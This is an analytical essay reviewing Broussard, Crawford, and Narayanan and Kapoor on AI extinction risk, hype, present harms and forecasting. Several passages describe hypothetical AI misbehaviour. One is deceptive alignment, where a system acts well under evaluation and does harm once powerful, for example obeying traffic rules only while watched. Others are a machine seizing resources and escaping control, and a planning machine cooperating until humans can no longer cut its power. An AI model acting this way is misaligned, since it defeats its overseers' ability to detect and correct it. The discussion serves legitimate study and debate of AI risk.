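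A few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared, Vo (2023) asked Broussard about it in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*. She replied that people should center their conversations on "the real harms that are being experienced by real people every day". She mentioned a welfare-fraud algorithm in Rotterdam that, in her account, simply picked out recent immigrants. In Social Science Space's *Interview Describes Biases That Manifest In Artificial Intelligence Systems*, she likewise wants stories about AI to center on what is real. Both answers are about where attention should go, and in her reply to Vo she gave no evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from people like the immigrants in Rotterdam.

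She came closer to a motive claim when Vo asked about "doomerism". She said many people who make technology like to portray it as mysterious and powerful because this keeps outsiders from questioning it and persuades customers to spend more. A company could profit from this mystery without mentioning extinction, so her remark supports the motive claim only if extinction warnings also persuade customers to spend more.

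In the same interview she called large language models an impressive scientific achievement and "fun to use for the first 20 minutes". She was willing to believe they were useful for something, but did not yet know what. She thought people should not be scared of them, though she recommended the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on their dangers.

Broussard's 2025 commentary is blunter. In October 2024 she loaded *Artificial Unintelligence* into NotebookLM, a Google product based on a large language model, and asked it to summarize each chapter. One summary ended with a hope that technology would enhance our lives rather than threaten them. She objected to the idea that technology threatens our lives at all, and wrote that she usually goes out of her way to explain that AI is "not an existential threat, merely another technology". This claim is far broader than her remark about song recommendations,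 and she didn't argue for it in the commentary.

She did give evidence that the software makes mistakes. Her book describes kindergarteners who count the pockets in their classroom, and NotebookLM turned this into a story about pocket money. She attributed the error to the way language models choose a statistically likely next word, since "pocket money" is a much more common phrase than "pocket data". In spring 2024, she and her students had also worked with the investigative startup Proof News to test five major chatbots on the American presidential election. The chatbots gave inaccurate information more than half the time.

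The commentary reprints the 2018 passage on general and narrow AI unrevised and applies the same analysis to generative AI. But the distinction fits these newer systems less well. The Titanic model could do only one thing, while NotebookLM summarized a book and then criticized its own summaries, with some justification, for using too much bold type. Broussard could answer that a language model also does just one thing, which is predict the next word. But then "narrow" describes how the system produces its output and tells us little about how many jobs it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this difficulty by treating generality as a ladder. The mistakes AI systems made in 2024 are also a poor guide to what the systems of 2026 can do.

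### Whether a machine has to exist before people worry about it

People could be right to worry about general AI even if Broussard is right that it does not exist, because precautions have to come before the thing they guard against. A city, for example, needs to write its building code before an earthquake happens.

Broussard reasons this way about cars. In 2007 she rode in a self-driving car that, by her account, almost killed her in a Boeing parking lot. Her book explains why a self-driving school bus is "guaranteed to crash", and she gave that warning without waiting for a school district to buy one.

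To dismiss the worry, she needs the stronger premise that general AI is impossible or extremely remote. She sometimes asserts something like this. In RexLegendi's summary, the industry promises a future that "was never possible to begin with". But her examples show particular systems failing at particular tasks, which can't establish that no later system will succeed. Aggarwal took from the book that mathematics could teach a car to park but would not scale to the more complex task of driving. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though they don't operate everywhere and took far longer to arrive than many companies had promised.

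Broussard was more careful about doctors in 2023, when she told Vo that AI might replace radiologists "someday" but "not anytime soon". Such a forecast could be a good reason to spend less on preparation now, but not to spend nothing, particularly if the preparation would take decades.

The argument for early precautions also has a weakness, because people may prepare for the wrong machine. In the 1980s many researchers put their hopes in expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as written rules. Broussard recounts that the approach fell out of favor when human knowledge proved too complex to write down. Someone who spent that decade learning to check such rules for errors would have had little to offer the makers of a language model, which learns its patterns from data. Early work makes more sense when it does not depend on the machine's design, as with giving regulators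 the power to halt a dangerous product or training people to investigate accidents.

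## Atlas of AI: utopia and catastrophe as twin errors

Broussard doubts general AI because of what computers cannot do. Kate Crawford, a senior researcher at Microsoft when she wrote her book and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, does not need to settle whether general AI is possible. She complains that people who marvel at AI and people who dread it both focus on the machine, when they should look at who owns it, what goes into it and who is harmed by it.

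Crawford (2021), in *Atlas of AI*, treats AI as an extractive industry, and she later told TIME that it is "the extractive industry of the 21st century". She argues that AI companies extract minerals and energy from the earth, work from badly paid people, and data from nearly everyone. Later chapters cover how AI systems classify people, purportedly read their emotions, and serve the state.

### From a lithium pond to a data center

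Her first chapter opens on a flight over Silicon Valley, but she soon drives east to Silver Peak, Nevada, a town of about 125 people on the edge of an underground lake of lithium brine. The chain from there to an AI system runs roughly as follows:

1. Pumps bring the brine to the surface, where it evaporates in green ponds. The chemical company Albemarle acquired the operation in 2014, and it was the only working lithium mine in the United States when Crawford visited.
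2. Manufacturers put the lithium into rechargeable batteries. A smartphone's battery contains about three-tenths of an ounce.
3. The batteries run the phones, laptops and home assistants through which people use AI, and they supply backup power to the data centers behind them.
4. The average smartphone lasts 4.7 years. Discarded devices end up in dumps in places like Ghana and Pakistan.

Crawford does not show that lithium from Silver Peak reached any particular AI system, because she traces the material rather than individual shipments. Most of her figures also concern cars, and the mine would keep most of its customers if every AI laboratory closed. The battery of one Tesla Model S needs about 138 pounds of lithium, as much as 7,000 smartphones need, and she cites an estimate that Tesla alone used half of the world's lithium hydroxide.

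Her account of ImageNet ties the extraction more closely to AI, because the photographs and labor went directly into a dataset used to train AI. ImageNet is a collection of labeled pictures that researchers have used since 2009 to train and test machine vision. Its creators took the pictures from search engines, including people's selfies and vacation photos, without telling the people in them. They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to sort them at 50 a minute. The workers had 2,832 categories for people alone, including "loser" and "kleptomaniac", and a woman lying on a beach towel was labeled a kleptomaniac. After an art project publicized the categories in 2019, the ImageNet team removed 1,593 of them.

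### Enchanted determinism

The book's conclusion compares DeepMind's diagram of what AlphaGo Zero learned about Go with the blueprint of a Google data center in Oregon. The diagram leaves out machines, workers, money and carbon emissions. The blueprint shows three buildings of 68,680 square feet, and by a 2008 estimate the center would use as much energy as 82,000 homes. Google's lobbyists had negotiated for six months to get tax exemptions and cheap electricity for it. Crawford thinks the industry has taught people to imagine AI as something like the Go diagram.

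Crawford and Alexander Campolo, a historian of technology, call the resulting attitude enchanted determinism. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) is about deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo Zero and most AI since, which often works well although nobody can fully explain how it reaches its results. People see such a system as enchanted because it seems to come from beyond the known world, and as deterministic because they expect the patterns it finds to predict everyday life with certainty. An official who tells a welfare claimant that nobody knows why the software flagged her, but that it is surely right, holds both views.

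Crawford fears the political effect of this aura, which makes a system look "too complex to regulate and too powerful to refuse". *To Solve the AI Problem, Rely on Policy, Not Technology*, an Issues in Science and Technology podcast with Crawford, says in its summary that people who see AI this way overlook their own ability to govern it.

### The "metaphysical twins"

Superintelligence comes up on pages 213 to 215, where Crawford argues in five steps:

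1. Enchanted determinism takes two forms. Utopians offer computing as the solution to any problem. Dystopians blame algorithms for bad results as though the algorithms acted on their own, apart from the people and institutions around them.
2. At its extreme, the dystopian form becomes the theory that a superintelligence could emerge and dominate or destroy humans.
3. Both forms ignore history and locate power solely in the technology. Crawford calls them "metaphysical twins", and their common error technological determinism, which usually means the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt.
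4. If AI is what will save or ruin society, people can ignore economic and political forces. She lists unfettered neoliberalism, austerity, racial inequality and the exploitation of labor.
5. Meanwhile, extractive computing systems already dominate a great many people, a fact that theorists of superintelligence rarely face.

A little later, Crawford applies the word "distract" to something narrower than extinction, the illusion that AI systems are disembodied brains that produce knowledge independently of their creators, their infrastructure and the rest of the world. This illusion draws attention away from whom the systems serve, what political and economic arrangements produce them, and what they do to the planet. Her chief example is the enthusiasm of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who compared his program's style of play to "chess from another dimension". On this account, a promise of abundance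 distracts people as much as a prophecy of doom does. Bender and Hanna later turned this similarity into the claim that doomers and boosters are one camp.

This is a claim about attention, not motive, though Crawford offers no measurements to support it. She describes what a way of thinking lets people overlook, and she doesn't accuse any company of spreading fear of superintelligence to hide its mines. Her two notes on superintelligence cite only Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, and she was writing two years before the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. She comes closest to alleging a motive when she borrows the anthropologist F. G. Bailey's phrase "obscuring by mystification" for a technique of making something look inevitable, which implies that someone uses it, but she doesn't say who.

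Some later writers have been less restrained. Thomasen and Kellen (2025) write in *Smoke & Mirrors* that critics who use the concept show how people strategically use claims of magic to avoid legal or moral responsibility. Establishing that the claims are strategic would require evidence of what companies intended. The argument also concerns claims of magic, which someone selling AI can make without mentioning extinction.

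Reviewers have added the claim that an AI catastrophe is improbable. The New York Review of Books (2021) praised Crawford's book and then, relying on a different one, called the fear that AI will outwit us "the stuff of sciencefiction" so far. Crawford herself argues that AlphaGo is "statistical analysis at scale" and not magic. She is right, but her description only explains how the program wins. It doesn't limit what a later program might do, since Bostrom's pi machine could also run on statistics.

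### Where the extinction argument puts the power

Even if utopians and dystopians share an assumption, one of them may be correct. If one doctor thinks a new drug cures everything and another thinks it is deadly, both believe the drug is powerful. Testing the drug would settle their dispute, and even if both doctors had ignored the manufacturer's profits, that would not show that the drug is harmless. The two groups also have different goals, since utopians want AI everywhere and many people who fear extinction want companies to stop building it.

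Crawford's charge about disembodied brains also doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument. His machine seeks more computers because calculation requires hardware, which requires resources. A mind that needed no minerals or electricity would have no reason to seize anyone's. The second step of the extinction argument therefore depends on the material facts that fill her first chapter. Those facts also suggest an objection she doesn't make, that people could cut off the electricity from Oregon, the cobalt from Congo and the thousands of maintenance workers that a machine needs. This is a serious objection to the fifth step, loss of control, but it would weaken as machines took over the mining and repairs, and a machine able to plan would cooperate until then.

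Her charge that such theories locate all power in the technology fits better. Bostrom's reasoning implies that it hardly matters whether a hospital or an army built a capable machine, because almost any goal leads it to the same behavior. The 2023 statement on extinction also fits her description. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed it, but its one sentence mentions a risk "from AI" and no company, investor or government. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that, judging by the history of technology, the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Narayanan later co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*.

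Still, supporters of the extinction argument can take companies and states into account. Suppose two companies are equally close to building a superhuman system, and each could spend six months on safety tests. If both test or neither does, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one tests, the other wins. If both care most about winning, both will skip the tests, because skipping improves a company's chances whatever its rival does. Their chances remain even, but the machine is more dangerous than if both had tested. The blame for a catastrophe would then fall on the competition and on governments that could have required the tests. The 2023 pause letter criticized such an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, and Bostrom discussed races of this kind in *Superintelligence*. People are also central to the other route to extinction, in which a small group uses AI to design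 a weapon.

Crawford had come across such arguments. In the notes to her chapter on the state, she cites "AI Race for Strategic Advantage" by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the Cambridge centre for existential risk, and Stephen Cave. They warned that a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and that talk of a race had its own dangers.

Her conclusion suggests two answers. In the first, she writes that talk of an AI war between the United States and China helps the largest technology companies get government support and avoid restrictions. A company can say that it must hurry because its rival will not wait, and then use the fear of losing to argue for less regulation. This is a good reason to distrust the story when a company tells it. But the story may still be true, and someone who wants both sides to slow down can tell it too.

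The second answer is stronger. Crawford thinks that once people treat AI's expansion as unstoppable, they can only patch it afterwards with privacy laws, cleaner data and ethics boards. She wants them to ask first why anyone should use AI for a given purpose. In the example of the two companies, tests make the machine safer, but nobody asks whether either company should build it. The example also leaves out the miners and the people who label the data.

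Yet many people who fear extinction do ask whether anyone should build it. HASTAC's *On Tools and Ploughshares*, a doctoral student's review of Crawford's concluding chapter, applies her criticism to both "doomer" and "accelerationist" stories, because people who passively accept either one forget that they can refuse. But the signers of the pause letter asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, and Crawford's "politics of refusal" consists of similar demands, such as those that led some cities to ban facial recognition. The pause would have been short, and the signers' reasons differed from hers, but they too rejected the idea that whatever can be built will be.

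Crawford is willing to reason about the ruin of civilization decades ahead when the economy is the cause. In her closing chapter, on Jeff Bezos and space travel, she takes seriously *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report whose baseline models showed resources and population collapsing before 2100. She faults it mainly for not predicting how the world economy would make new and more harmful kinds of mining profitable, and adds in a note that some scholars now find its models too optimistic.

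Another note retells "Autofac", a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick. Automatic factories built to produce consumer goods keep running after a war and cannot stop. They use up the planet's resources and threaten the last survivors. Crawford wonders how Bezos's plans would differ if this story had inspired him. She means the story as a comment on endless growth, but it also contains most of the extinction argument: people set a goal, the machines need resources to pursue it, and people can't correct the machines.

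### Two kinds of domination

The fifth step of Crawford's argument relies on the word "dominated", but the theory she criticizes is about a machine dominating people, while her cases are about people using machines to dominate other people. Her account of warehouse work includes penalties for too many bathroom breaks and wristbands that vibrate when a worker makes an error. An employer chose the wristbands and profits from them, as Crawford herself would insist. By her own reasoning, then, the warehouse is not an early case of what Bostrom fears.

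AI and Faith's *Review of Kate Crawford's Atlas of AI*, by David Zvi Kalman, blurs this difference. Kalman writes that for Crawford the singularity "has already happened", because people bundled some rather problematic technologies together, called the bundle artificial intelligence and treated it as more than the sum of its parts. This reading gives "singularity" a new meaning. The fact that people adopted a misleading name isn't evidence for or against machines one day improving themselves beyond human control.

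Present harms and extinction also differ in what people can do afterwards. Crawford points out that American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder until 1973, and that activists spent years getting the classification removed. She concludes that harmful systems change when people organize against them. Some present harms can't be undone either. She writes that mining profits helped finance a long conflict in and around Congo in which thousands died. But the neighbors and children of the dead can still organize to end the trade, while extinction would leave nobody to do so.

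Permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, and a government might bring it about by using AI to make itself impossible to remove. Crawford describes the beginnings of this in the United States, where police and immigration officials now use kinds of surveillance that were once confined to spy agencies, often through private contractors who answer to few people. A reader who accepts her account has a reason to worry about an existential risk, though one in which AI systems work exactly as their owners intend.

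Crawford's question about whom AI systems serve is especially a problem for alignment, the usual remedy for extinction risk. The New York Review of Books notes that the signers of the 2015 open letter, which demanded AI that does what we want, included researchers at Palantir, a company that helps the American authorities round up undocumented immigrants. If Palantir's software finds exactly the people its customer wants to find, it is aligned, and the immigrants are no better off. Engineers could completely solve the first of the five steps and leave every harm in Crawford's book in place. Their work would still be useful, because a machine nobody can control would be bad for immigrants too.

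### Agents and accountability

Crawford seems at least as impressed by the technology as she was in 2021. She told TIME that people underestimate the social and political effects of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, even though every newspaper covers it. "We're thinking too small," she said, predicting that it would change how people see and understand the world. A strict reader of her book might call that technological determinism. She is also still concerned with extraction, and said that generative AI uses between 1,000 and 5,000 times as much energy and water as traditional AI.

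In March 2026 she spoke at the Mobile World Congress, a technology fair in Barcelona. Ahmed (2026), in *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*, reports that she talked mostly about agents, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. She asked what limits there should be on their use, and told her audience to imagine them on a battlefield. She complained of a "shell game" in which the designer, the company that deploys the agent, its business client and the final user can all say they don't yet know who is responsible. She proposes "accountability forensics", systems that trace where each decision was made.

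Neither interview covers extinction, but her remarks about agents bear on her older argument. In 2021 she criticized people who treat algorithms as independent agents. Five years later companies were selling products called agents, and she still maintained that their intelligence is "statistical probability at scale" and completely different from human intelligence. She could consistently say that somebody gives an agent whatever independence it has. The harder case is an agent that does something none of the four parties wanted. Tracing the decision would then show who should pay for the damage, but not why the software did it or how to prevent the next case, which misalignment researchers try to work out.

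Her proposals have also become more practical. The HASTAC reviewer fairly complained that the book dismisses the possibility of turning AI to better uses and calls for united movements without a program for uniting them. Crawford had compared making AI democratic to making weapons factories democratic in the service of peace. In Barcelona she told an industry audience that the standards for agents were not yet set and that people at events like that one would help decide them. She also expected regulators to demand a clear chain of responsibility, which is wise, given the distrust she expresses in her book for companies that write their own rules.

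## AI Snake Oil: a case against AGI alarm that takes AI seriously

Crawford was writing about the owners of AI, so she could leave open whether machines will ever outthink people. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer science professor, and Sayash Kapoor, one of his doctoral students, devote a chapter of *AI Snake Oil* to that question. The book grew out of a 2019 talk in which Narayanan explained how to recognize AI "snake oil". TIME reports that people downloaded the slides tens of thousands of times. Despite the book's title, the two think some AI works very well.

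### Predictive and generative AI

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, ask readers to imagine a world whose only word for cars, bicycles and spacecraft is "vehicle". People there argue furiously about whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. The authors think "artificial intelligence" causes the same confusion, because it covers technologies that have little in common. They mainly distinguish two:

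- Predictive AI forecasts a person's future behavior, or sometimes their health, so that an institution can decide how to treat that person. Courts use it to decide whom to release before trial, and employers use it to choose whom to hire.
- Generative AI produces text, images, speech or music on request. ChatGPT is the best-known example.

*AI Snake Oil* defines snake oil as AI that does not and cannot work as advertised, and finds most of it in predictive AI. In one case, software estimated that an 85-year-old Medicare patient would be ready to leave care in 17 days. When the 17 days were up, she was in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help, but her insurer stopped paying anyway.

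*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes a larger failure. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One cause was an input that recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. This let the model "predict" sepsis in old records when a doctor had already spotted it, but the input was no help to doctors who still needed the warning, because they hadn't yet prescribed the antibiotics.

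The authors accept that better auditing might have caught that mistake. But they claim that predictive AI will probably never work, because what people will do is hard to predict. They report evidence that the tools courts use to judge defendants are only slightly more accurate than random guessing. They go further than O'Neil, who thought a biased risk model might still improve on the judges it advised.

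*AI Snake Oil* calls the progress of generative AI "genuine and remarkable". The technology can write working snippets of code from a description, and people who can't program have built simple apps with it. Its authors use chatbots to format citations and to get through papers in fields they don't know, and they encourage their students to use AI. They are also blunt about its faults. When Google advertised its chatbot Bard with an answer that contained an error about astronomy, the company's market value fell by $100 billion. They compare giving everyone these tools to giving everyone a free buzzsaw. A reviewer for Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, found the title confusing because it doesn't describe half of the book.

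Narayanan and Kapoor grant this much, so to answer the extinction argument they have to show that AI will progress slowly enough, or that people's defenses will be good enough, to keep it under control. They cannot dismiss the argument by saying that AI doesn't work.

### The ladder of generality

Where Broussard separated general AI from narrow AI, Narayanan and Kapoor describe "a gradual increase in generality". A computing system is more general if people can give it a new task with less work. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, a sympathetic account of the chapter by a graduate of the Princeton program where Narayanan teaches, follows the ladder through these rungs:

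1. Special-purpose machines. Engineers built each device for one job, such as tabulating a census. A new job required a new device.
2. General-purpose computers. From the middle of the 20th century, one machine could run many programs. A new job required only new software.
3. Machine learning. The computer finds its own rules in examples. A new job requires a set of data and a learning algorithm that suits it.
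4. Pretrained language models, such as GPT-4. The developer has already trained the system on an enormous amount of text. For a new job, the user describes it in plain English.

Broussard's Titanic model belongs on the third rung because she had to start with a table of passengers. NotebookLM, which summarized her book on request, belongs on the fourth.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AGI a "serious long-term possibility" but add that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet". They don't know whether any current research will lead to another rung, or how many rungs remain, so they can't say how close we are to the top. Perhaps they meant only that the systems of 2024 still did many things badly. Anyone could check that at the time, but the judgment needs revising with each new system.

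The ladder undermines the idea that AGI will arrive on a particular day and change everything at once, but it is weaker evidence that the steps will be small. The move from collecting data to typing a request in English was a large one, and the next could be too.

### Why they expect gradual progress

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion by arguing that people have used computers to improve computing for decades. Early programmers wrote in binary code until others built compilers, programs that translate a more readable language into ones and zeros. Cloud services later cut the work of setting up a server from hours to a few clicks. Chatbots that write code continue the trend. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI research to become increasingly automated, without a single moment when self-improvement begins.

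Their other reason is that the easy data will run out. "Most human knowledge is tacit and cannot be codified," they write, so beyond some point an AI system will have to learn from dealing with people, and much of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people, such as drug trials. Their 2025 essay compares two systems that learned from their own experience. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, became better at chess than any human in a few hours. Self-driving cars improved in a similar cycle, as better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That took more than two decades because a mistake on a real street can kill someone. In Bostrom's ratio, recalcitrance rises as the easy data runs out.

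The history of compilers is less reassuring than *AI Snake Oil* suggests. Suppose a research project used to take ten days, and tools have cut that to one, nearly all of it a person's work. A machine that did that work could speed up the project by a larger factor than all the earlier tools combined. Progress would then be gradual until people were no longer the bottleneck, and might be very fast afterwards. It would still be slow if each experiment needed weeks of computing time.

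The point about data also doesn't apply equally to every field. *AI Snake Oil: Exercises and discussion prompts*, a guide for teachers published in the authors' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, says that most AI research is purely computational and involves no experiments on people. The need for drug trials and tests on public streets might therefore slow progress in medicine and self-driving cars without slowing AI research much.

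Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of research matters little. That is true of the sepsis tool, which harmed nobody until hospitals used it. It is less clearly true of a system that can act on its own, because its developer runs it before release and may give it access to other software then.

### Whether a powerful machine would pursue a foolish goal

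Even slow progress could end in a machine that nobody can control. People who fear this often compare humans with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species. Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparison misidentifies the source of human power. They write that prehistoric people were only slightly better than animals at shaping their environment, so their descendants' power comes from technology, which includes AI. They therefore think the right comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI, and they see no reason to expect AI alone to win.

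That holds only if the AI helping people is on their side. The authors explain how it might not be when they argue against letting a few companies dominate the market. They recall the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when one flaw exposed a vast number of computers because they all ran the same software. If most people's AI assistants were copies of one model and that model had the wrong goal, people could not rely on its help when they needed it. A human partner may also add nothing. The authors accept that a person playing chess alongside a computer can hardly do better than follow its advice, though they expect few other tasks to become like chess.

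AI Snake Oil answers the fear of a misguided machine with a variation on Bostrom's paper-clip machine, which turns everything, including what people need to live, into paper clips. In this version, someone tells a robot to fetch paper clips from a store as quickly as possible. Taking this literally, the robot might run red lights or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The book argues that organizations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well, so a machine too senseless to run an errand would never get the chance to take over the world.

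This is a good answer to stories in which a machine misunderstands an order. But, as Bostrom argued, a competent machine may not share our goals. A reader of Understanding AI gave the example of a drug addict who pulls off a complex burglary to spend the next week high. Sending a robot to buy paper clips would not reveal its real goals, because if it knew its owners were watching, it would stop at red lights and pay.

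The authors discuss this possibility as deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under evaluation and does harm once it has enough power. They accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and keep safeguards outside the model in case both methods fail.

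Gradual progress in AI helps, because the first systems to deceive people would probably do it clumsily, and people could learn from catching them. But researchers can infer little from the cases they have caught about how many they missed. And even if deception is an engineering problem, engineers might not solve it before companies hand more important work to AI.

### Defending the targets

Narayanan and Kapoor end Chapter 5 with policy. They consider research on aligning a future superintelligence "inherently limited" because nobody can test a method on a machine that doesn't exist. They would rather protect the things that a hostile person or machine might attack.

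Their main example is a pandemic. AI might one day make it easier to create a dangerous virus, but laboratories can already create one. Safer laboratories and controls on the necessary materials would help against terrorists, with or without AI, and against careless scientists. Similarly, hackers have long had programs that search for software flaws, but developers run the same programs before release and fix what they find. In 2025 the authors added phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving up a password. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so the authors would put the main defenses in email filters, browsers and staff training.

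They call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The 2025 essay groups the measures under four headings:

- Protecting foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labor markets.
- Building knowledge and skill, through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government.
- Preparing for particular dangers, with early warnings, compulsory reports of accidents, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI.
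- Spreading AI and its oversight more widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

The authors recommend the first three whatever AI turns out to be. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control. They oppose the main alternative, nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licenses, export controls and bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of using it keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. If nonproliferation succeeded, it would also bring back the Windows problem, because everyone would depend on a few models.

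However, defenses may lag behind attacks. Suppose an attacker and a hospital both have an AI system that can find a flaw in the hospital's software within a minute. The attacker can exploit the flaw that afternoon, while the hospital takes a month to test and install the repair. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that institutions take years or decades to adopt new tools. That makes a lag more likely, because institutions do most of the defending, while criminals can try new software without anyone's approval.

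The lag is a reason to consider some restrictions alongside resilience. A developer could give a powerful flaw-finding tool to hospitals and software companies months before anyone else. Like nonproliferation, this would limit access for a while, and the time would be used to strengthen the targets.

### How far they make the attention claim

The chapter's headings cover expert opinion, the ladder, accelerating progress, rogue AI, a global ban and defense against specific threats, and none concerns attention. *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes the chapter as a critical evaluation of claims about existential risk that finds "several shortcomings and fallacies" in popular discussion. This summary is closest to the improbability claim. The introduction comes closer to the attention claim when it criticizes the "hype, fear, and misinformation"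 that accompanied the spread of generative AI. But it treats the resulting confusion as a problem for people trying to tell which products work, and a later chapter blames companies, researchers and journalists for the hype. The book's case against AGI alarm therefore doesn't depend on the attention claim.

Narayanan had been more explicit in 2023, when he and Kapoor responded to the pause letter in their newsletter, then also called AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. The title is unfair, since the letter included questions about propaganda and lost jobs. The more accurate subtitle lists misinformation, effects on labor, and safety as risks, but "not in the way the letter implies."

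Techdirt reports that Narayanan called the letter's questions about nonhuman minds "nonsense" and "ridiculous". In a tweet it also quotes, he called them valid long-term concerns that had been "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". He is claiming that these concerns divert attention and, more strongly, that somebody used them for that purpose, which "strategically" implies. To support the stronger claim, he would have to say who did this and how he knows. In the tweet, he is also less dismissive of the danger itself than "nonsense" suggests.

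Narayanan, writing with Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard but without Kapoor, replied more carefully to the extinction statement of May 2023. The three granted that the year's advances had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would go rogue and wipe out humanity. They objected to calling this a global priority because a priority should be urgent as well as important, and they pointed to a pandemic still in progress and a war in Ukraine that had made nuclear war an imminent threat. This argument about ranking could be right even if the statement drew no attention away from other problems, but only if preparation for rogue AI can wait.

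By 2025 the claim about distraction had become narrower. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that reliance on nonproliferation "directs attention away from more robust defenses", and that safety researchers study what models could do while neglecting how criminals use them. Most of what they considered neglected was better protection against catastrophe. They also thought alarm could help. Governments have long spent too little on preventing pandemics, they note, and if fear of AI made them spend more, "that would be a good outcome."

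### Why they reject extinction probabilities

Semafor introduced its 2023 interview with the pair, *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil*, by saying they would explain why they were "confident" that AI posed no existential risk. A year later, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they considered three ways to justify an estimate of that risk and argued that nobody has good grounds for one.

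A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened. Forecasters can't use animal extinctions or the industrial revolution to work out whether people will lose control of a superintelligence.

A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers estimate the danger from huge asteroids by observing thousands of small impacts and working out how much rarer larger ones are. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.

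That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with strong records spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were as follows.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
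| Expert forecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A good record doesn't settle who is right, the authors argue, because it can't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One always gives the true chance. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

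1. Their methods give different answers for only 1 event in 100.
2. On those events, the cautious forecaster's score is worse by something like a hundredth of a point.
3. Averaged over all events, she falls behind by about 1/100 × 1/100, or one ten-thousandth of a point.
4. Luck moves scores far more than that, and the number of forecasts needed to detect a gap grows with the square of 1 ÷ the gap. That makes about 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million.

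The authors conclude that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable", which is too strong. Someone who suspected it could test the forecaster by asking only about rare events. If the cautious forecaster gave a 1 percent chance to each of 1,000 events whose true chance was one in a million, her forecasts would imply that about ten would happen, but almost certainly none would. The lack of comparable cases is a better objection, since a person who predicts rare floods well may have no special insight into superintelligence.

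They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In a footnote, they acknowledge reasons the estimates might be too low, but find them less persuasive. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, because a liberal state should not limit it "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject."

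Unreliable estimates do not show that a risk is small. The objections to an estimate of 3 percent also apply to one of 0.01 percent. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that a count of deaths from AI so far would probably produce a very low figure for extinction risk, but the figure would describe existing systems and not the future ones that people fear. One reader of the 2024 essay objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and asked how the authors could be sure that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Their claim about restrictions is also a forecast, and past cases support it no better than they support the extinction estimates.

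A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that giving numerical forecasts makes people accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They support forecasting milestones such as economic effects and object only to using extinction estimates in policy.

Their essay gives good reason not to treat the tournament's medians as measurements, but it doesn't say what a government should do without a number. Price and Connelly started from the same ignorance and put the burden of proof on anyone who would dismiss the danger. Statistics can't settle where that burden should fall, which depends partly on how much people would have to give up for a precaution.

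### AI as a normal technology

The Jotwell reviewer thought that chapter 5 contained the authors' case in "inchoate form" and that later essays developed it. The April 2025 essay is the fullest version. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Berkman Klein Center (2025) mentions the comparison with electricity in its notice of the essay. The authors call AI "normal" because they think that people can keep control of it, as they have of other powerful tools, and that it will change society over decades. They renamed their newsletter after the essay in September 2025.

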